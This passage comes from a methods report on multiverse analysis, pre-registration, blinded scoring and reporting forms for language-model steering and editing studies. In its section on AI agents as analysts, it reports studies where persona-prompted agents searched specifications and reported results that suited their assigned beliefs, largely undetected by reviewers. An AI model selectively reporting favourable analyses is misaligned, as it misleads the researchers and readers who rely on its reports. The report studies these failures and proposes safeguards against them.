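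The whole project used 1,138 hours of GPU time and cost about $775. A steering team could use the same approach for vector strength, where nearby values probably give similar results. Judges and templates have no natural order, so the surrogate has to learn from the data how similar they are. In either case, the team should hold out some finished specifications and check how well the surrogate predicts them, since it may fit as poorly as the regression did for the hurricane multiverse.

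### AI agents as analysts

In 2026, several groups had AI agents carry out analyses that would once have required many human teams. The agents analyzed data from fields such as political science, health and finance, and none of these studies examined interventions on language models.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact quantity to estimate. The three datasets covered red cards given by soccer referees, a trial of AI coding assistants, and US election surveys. The study used four language models and five *personas*, which are instructions about the analyst's attitude. One persona was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, one told the agent to look for supporting results, and one openly encouraged it to keep searching until it found some.

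An AI auditor approved 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. Approved analyses of the same data still differed widely, and on the election surveys some found a positive effect while others found a negative one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the most determined one, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs from the two searching personas and about a fifth of the runs from the other personas, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

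*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used subtler personas. Each agent got a short paragraph describing a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent tried 100 specifications over ten rounds and chose one to report.

On the immigration question, the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys, the gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it (calculated before rounding). The gap in statistical significance was about nine times as large among the agents as among the human teams. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years to remove any real link, the estimates of agents with opposing beliefs still differed by 0.008.

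Reading the final reports would not have exposed the problem. A second AI system found no major error in 86% of them, and in a sample of 40, a majority of human reviewers passed 31. The human reviewers agreed only modestly, so a pass is weak evidence that a report is sound.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value* (multiverse value) to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have reported. For a result t,

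m = 2 × min(share of analyses with results ≤ t, share with results ≥ t).

If 30 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, then m = 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. The m-value compares the reported result with results from other analyses of the same data, unlike a p-value, which compares it with results from the same analysis of hypothetical new data.

*Agentic Bootstrap* estimates the multiverse by collecting every specification that the agents try, not just the ones they report. For the immigration question, it used 60 runs divided equally among supportive, opposed and neutral personas. After review, 4,392 specifications remained, at a total cost of about $100. It then calculated an m-value for each of 897 human results. If those results were random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did.

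Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, and it may be. But honest results could also fall in the tails if people use sound methods that agents rarely try. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of statistical model that no agent had used.

The m-value also depends on who or what generates the analyses. Saraceno and Calcagnì decline to treat specifications as a random sample or their frequencies as probabilities. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a stated way of generating analyses. When they rebuilt the distribution with another company's agent, the human results kept nearly the same ranking by m-value (a correlation of 0.93).

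Sampling error is also a concern because specifications from the same run resemble each other. An m-value of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.005 if all 4,392 specifications were independent, but about 0.04 if each run counted as a single observation. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

### Reanalysing published papers

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents analyse the same financial data. Many agents rediscovered the same few choices. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none tried the approach that 58% of the human teams had used in an earlier study. Running more agents therefore doesn't guarantee a wider range of options.

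They then switched to a planned multiverse. One agent lists the options for a published paper, a second rejects invalid ones and chooses the significance test before anyone has seen a result, a third runs the specifications, and a fourth checks the code. They applied this to ten papers from a management journal, which produced 1,755 specifications at a median cost of $56 per paper. Depending on the paper, 22% to 100% of specifications had the published direction, and 0% to 78% were also statistically significant.

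These percentages depend partly on which model carries out the process. A model from another company repeated it and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, the share of significant results rose from 10% to 46% because the second model never proposed a control variable that the first had included in every analysis. For another, the share rose from 0% to 38% because the two models chose different significance tests.

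### Prompts, personas and safeguards

One objection to this work is that whoever writes the prompt can influence the conclusion. Calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, while a stated belief was enough to lead the agents of Miao and colleagues to different results. The number of attempts may explain this difference. In the second study, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged over the next nine, and they then reported results that suited their beliefs.

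Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their code, data and exact prompts, and to report the whole distribution of results. Miao and colleagues balance opposing personas with a neutral one, log every attempt and use a different company's model as the reviewer. Gao and Xiao never let an agent check its own work, and they recommend combining options proposed by several models. They leave interpretation to people and want the original researchers to have a chance to respond before anyone publishes an assessment of a named paper.

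Logging and separate roles make it harder to hide a search for a favourable result. They help less with blind spots that models share, or with an honest choice between two defensible significance tests. For evaluations of steering, editing or unlearning, it is probably safest for agents to suggest options and check code, and for people to decide which options are admissible.

Readers also need to see the alternatives. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people AI-generated data analyses and measured how their beliefs changed. People who saw only one analysis, with an extreme result, shifted their beliefs too far towards that result and rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves. Those who saw several analyses ended up closer to the median of the multiverse. Most of the benefits were smaller with nine analyses than with three.

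## What should be fixed in advance and reported?

A team that lists its specifications after seeing the results can pick ones that favor its claim, so a multiverse analysis needs the same safeguards as a single analysis. Psychology, medicine and machine learning have developed several that also work for experiments on language models.

### Pre-registration

Short and colleagues argue that a team needs an advance plan even if it intends to run every analysis, because without one the team can drop unfavourable specifications afterwards. They recommend registering the options considered, the reasons for keeping or rejecting them, and how the team will summarise the results.

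*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-stage preregistration form for models that need tuning before testing. Before any training, researchers record the question, the data, the metrics with their thresholds, and the baselines. After tuning but before the test, they record the final settings, whether anyone has already used the test data, and any changes to the first stage. A steering team could fill in the first stage before computing any vectors, and the second after choosing a layer and strength but before generating replies to the test prompts.

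Hofman and colleagues use an earlier study of how often people share social media posts to show why the metric belongs in the first stage. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts is right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variance. A researcher who tries both could publish the first as a success and never mention the second.

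In a small trial, six PhD students used the form while predicting teenage depression from survey answers. One had registered a plan to replace missing answers with the mean, later decided that the most common answer would be better, and kept to the plan. But when the researchers asked what the students would do after a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result. A form doesn't prevent this, so it would be safer for a colleague to hold the test prompts until the team has filed the second stage.

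Another student wanted to register two approaches. Hofman and colleagues would allow this if the student also specified in the plan whether they would report both or use a fixed rule to choose between them. A registered multiverse applies the same idea to every combination of options.

Other people must be able to check when a plan was written. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, recorded its predictions in dated files with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper states that these are local records, not entries in a third-party registry. A team could replace a local file and its hash together, so a public registry gives stronger evidence.

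Registering a plan lets readers see what changed, even when the plan itself contained a mistake. In a safety study, Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy and later realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras kept them as a control and added a real sycophancy benchmark in an addendum. Gringras also added a sixth model, replaced the planned statistical model, and varied far fewer decisions in the published curves than the 29 on the registered list.

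Exploratory research is harder to plan, since nobody may know in advance which layers of a model will respond to steering. One solution is to explore on separate data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the EU, suggests dividing test items into three sets:

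- an exploratory set of two to five items, for reading the model's replies
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final result only

A team can explore freely on the first two sets and register its plan before opening the third. If an idea comes from the final results, the team can still write down the follow-up design before collecting new data. Gringras did this for the comparison of multiple choice with free text, and labelled the comparison exploratory because earlier results had prompted it.

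### Blinded scoring and blinded analysis

Blinded scoring keeps information about how a reply was produced from affecting the judge's rating. Gringras removed traces of the scaffold, the reasoning and the model's identity from replies before sending them to an LLM judge. The judge scored only 19.3% of the answers, and a program scored the rest by extracting a letter. A steering team can shuffle the replies and hide which ones it steered, although garbled text may still reveal them.

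Blinded analysis prevents researchers from choosing options because of the result. *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* describes a version in which a computer shifts the data by a hidden amount until everyone has agreed on the analysis. This would not be enough for a multiverse, because if a program added the same 5 points to the effect under every specification, the team could still see which judge gave the largest effect.

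For interventions, it is better to scramble the labels "treated" and "untreated" within each test item. The team can still count missing replies and compare the judges with human raters, but it can't tell which judge makes steering look better. Hofman and colleagues similarly shuffled the outcome columns in their trial data before giving it to students, so the students could study each variable without seeing what predicted depression.

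### Testing whether an effect is negligible

Unlike a non-significant result, an *equivalence test* can show that an effect is negligible. It checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

Suppose a team wants to show that its edits don't harm a model's general knowledge. Before testing, it sets a margin of 2 percentage points and decides to treat any smaller change as negligible. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of 2 points or more and one to rule out a gain that large.

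If accuracy changes by −0.8 points with a standard error of 0.4, the estimate is (−0.8 + 2) / 0.4 = 3 standard errors above the lower limit of −2 and (2 + 0.8) / 0.4 = 7 below the upper limit of 2. Both distances exceed 1.645, the usual threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the change is negligible by the team's definition. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, −0.8 ± 1.645 × 0.4, lies entirely between the two limits.

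| Change (points) | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.5 to −0.1 | Yes | Real but negligible |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | −1.0 to 0.6 | No | Negligible |
| −0.8 | 1.0 | −2.4 to 0.8 | No | Inconclusive |
| −3.0 | 0.5 | −3.8 to −2.2 | Yes | Harm larger than the margin |

The first row resembles Gringras's result for the ReAct scaffold, which was statistically significant (p = 0.017) despite being within the 2-point margin.

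The team has to set the margin in advance and justify it, because the first row would fail with a margin of 1 point. A smaller margin also requires more test questions, and halving the margin quadruples the number needed. If the edits turn 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the team needs about 2,100 questions for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 2 points.

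In a multiverse analysis, the team can run this test under every specification and sort the results into "negligible", "harmful" and "inconclusive". If the team only counted non-significant results, specifications with too little data would look like evidence of safety.

### Outside analysts and discarded runs

One team may overlook options that others would consider obvious. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) is a tutorial on involving outside researchers in choosing the options, with a worked example from a project on word processing in many languages. A steering team could ask five researchers, including one who doubts the method, to each name the single specification they would defend. It should collect the answers separately so that the researchers don't copy one another.

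*Introducing Synchronous Robustness Reports* proposes that outside teams reanalyse a paper's data and that the journal publish their short reports alongside the paper. It challenges sceptical editors to try this with about five articles before deciding whether it is practical.

Reporting every failed and discarded run prevents a team from presenting its best attempt as its only one. The International Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, and to label whether each log comes from a debugging, development or final run.

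Gringras accounts for all 2,696 answers excluded from the 62,808 collected. Most were sycophancy answers that came from the wrong Gemini model or had the wrong prompt. Another 625 were empty, and 519 of those had reached the length limit. The LLM judge could not score the remaining 5.

Another analyst might question dropping the 519 replies in this breakdown that used up their length limit without giving an answer. Such a reply is a kind of failure, so one could count all 519 as unsafe or incorrect instead.

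### What existing standards require

Few registration templates cover multiverses, but the *Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool*, or SMART, is an online form designed for them. Researchers enter every decision and option, mark each option as defensible or indefensible, and give a reason. The tool doesn't check whether the reasons are good. It generates all the combinations, and the researchers delete those that make no sense. They also state how they will summarise the results and correct for multiple comparisons, then export everything as a document that they can register.

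An optional second stage keeps only specifications of similar quality. Researchers run every specification on a small part of the data, such as 10%, and compare them on a measure of quality, such as an LLM judge's agreement with human raters, instead of the effect they are studying. A small sample can mislead. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time, its measured agreement rate has a standard error of 8 points on 20 replies and 2.5 points on 200. With only 20 replies, a strict threshold would mostly select judges by chance.

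*REFORMS* (2024) is a checklist of 32 items for scientific studies that use machine learning, based on a consensus of 19 researchers. It cites a finding that none of the quantitative papers in a leading sociology journal in 2018 described their estimands in enough detail. In *REFORMS checklist template*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues ask researchers to describe every model they trained, the range of settings they tried, how they chose the final ones, every metric they used and every exclusion. A reader can therefore learn which alternatives the researchers considered, but not what results those alternatives gave.

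The guide by the International Network calls pre-registration best practice for AI evaluations and suggests using several judges or scoring rubrics. But it focuses on tests of capability and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which many steering studies measure. It also does not cover how to interpret results. The guide builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until March 2026.

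In a separate NIST report on uncertainty, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models that can show how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. According to a summary by Future Ethics, they also ask evaluators to disclose their statistical model's assumptions and, in some cases, to report more than one such model. This resembles a multiverse analysis in which only the choice of statistical model varies.

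| Standard | What it requires about alternatives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues | Specify metrics and thresholds in advance; explain how to report any alternatives | Results for options the researcher did not choose |
| SMART | List every option with a reason for keeping or rejecting it; plan the summary | Failed runs, results and placebos |
| Kapoor and colleagues | List all models, settings and metrics | Results under alternative specifications |
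| International Network | Record the settings tried and discarded | How often the conclusion changes |

None of these four standards asks what share of specifications support the claim.

### Making hundreds of results readable

Readers can easily get lost in a large multiverse. In *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, Nettle sees the case for presenting all the reasonable specifications from the start, but usually centres the results on one because a single model is easier to follow. Nettle registers this primary analysis and prefers it to be simple. This works well with a multiverse, as long as the team chooses the primary specification in advance and gives the other results enough prominence.

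The type of plot also affects what readers understand. In *IPMAN*, Linde and colleagues compare the common ones using the hurricane study:

- A density plot shows how many specifications gave each result. It stays readable at any size, but it hides the decisions and can make the most common result look like the most probable one.
- A specification curve shows the decisions, but Linde and colleagues find it hard to read with 144 specifications and nearly impossible with all 1,728.
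- A multiverse plot, which Krähmer and Young introduced in 2026, puts a density plot above a heat map of the options behind each range of results. It handles large multiverses better, but the decisions with the most options take up the most space, even if they hardly matter.

Interactive charts let readers click on a result to see its specification, but most journals publish static figures. Linde and colleagues also cite the criticism that such charts leave interpretation to the reader.

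Their alternative is a decision tree that branches at each analytic choice. They prune the full tree to the most important decisions, so readers can see which combinations of choices lead to different results. For the invented formality study, a simple version made by hand reduces ten specifications to four rows.

| Scoring | Template | Cut-off | Specifications | Effect (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
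| LLM judge | Plain | 6 or 8 | 4 | 7 to 15 | Works |
| LLM judge | Chat | 6 | 2 | 7 to 11 | Works |
| LLM judge | Chat | 8 | 2 | −5 to −1 | No clear effect, or backfires |
| Word list | Either | None | 2 | 2 to 3 | No clear effect |

Readers can see where steering fails more easily from this table than from the statement that it works under six of ten specifications. But pruning has removed the information that the third row's two conclusions come from different judges, so the full results should still be available in an appendix or data file.

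### A reporting form for intervention studies

The form below combines requirements from the sources above with some new ones, marked "new" in the last column. The entries describe the formality study, with a few invented details.

| Item | Example entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and estimand | Steering increases the share of formal replies to everyday requests; the estimand is the change in percentage points at the selected layer and strength | Kapoor and colleagues; International Network |
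| Tuning | The team tried 20 combinations of layer and strength on 200 tuning prompts and kept the one with the largest effect among those with at least 95% readable replies | Kapoor and colleagues; International Network |
| Decisions, options and reasons | Two templates; two judges and a word list; two cut-offs. The team rejected a third judge that agreed with human raters on only 61% of replies | SMART |
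| Primary specification | Chat template, judge A, cut-off of 6 | Nettle |
| Margin for a negligible effect | 2 points | Gringras |
| Changes to the plan | The team added the word list after an outside researcher suggested it, before seeing any effects | Hofman and colleagues |
| Exclusions | None; unreadable replies count as not formal | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Specifications run and discarded | 12 combinations, 2 duplicates removed, 10 run, none failed | New as a count; the International Network asks for records of discarded settings |
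| Curve | All ten effects with error bars and the choices behind them | Short and colleagues |
| Share supporting the claim | 6 of 10; median effect 7 points, range −5 to 15 | Short and colleagues |
| Most influential decisions | Template and cut-off, each with a total importance of 50% among the eight specifications with judges | Short and colleagues, as an aim; new as a required entry |
| Placebo results | 3 of 99 random directions had a median effect of at least 7 points, so p = (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04 | New |
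| Saved outputs | All prompts, replies and judge ratings, plus the steering vector | International Network for the logs; new for the vector |

Short and colleagues also want researchers to explain the results in words instead of leaving readers to interpret a plot. The steering team might write, "In the planned analysis, steering increased the share of formal replies by 11 points. It had a clear positive effect under six of ten specifications, but not with the chat template and the stricter cut-off, or with the word list." The form doesn't set a pass mark. A regulator could add one, such as the 80% agreement in the filability rule, but would first have to check the list of options.

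Most of these items require little beyond the time to write them down. Placebos are the main exception, especially for unlearning. A team that can run only three should present them as a comparison, not a test, because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/4. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. Saved outputs and a record of discarded runs are good candidates, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

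### Would one standard protocol be better?

Researchers could avoid much of this work by agreeing on one template, one judge and one threshold. Scores from different papers would then be comparable, and nobody could choose a favourable specification. For the same reason, the International Network wants evaluators to score every model's outputs in the same way.

The risk of a standard protocol is that everyone adopts a flawed one. Teacher forcing with truncated answers was an informal standard in model editing. It made papers easier to compare, but their success rates were still unrealistic.

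A single protocol can also suit some models or purposes better than others. The International Network notes that a model's poor results with an unsuitable prompt are little evidence of what it could do with a better one. Another NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), favours evaluations that organisations design for their own needs over one-size-fits-all tests.

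If every team used a common protocol as its primary specification and ran a multiverse analysis around it, readers could compare results across papers and see how much each result depends on the protocol. Teams that also saved their edited or unlearned models could retest them if the protocol later turned out to be flawed.
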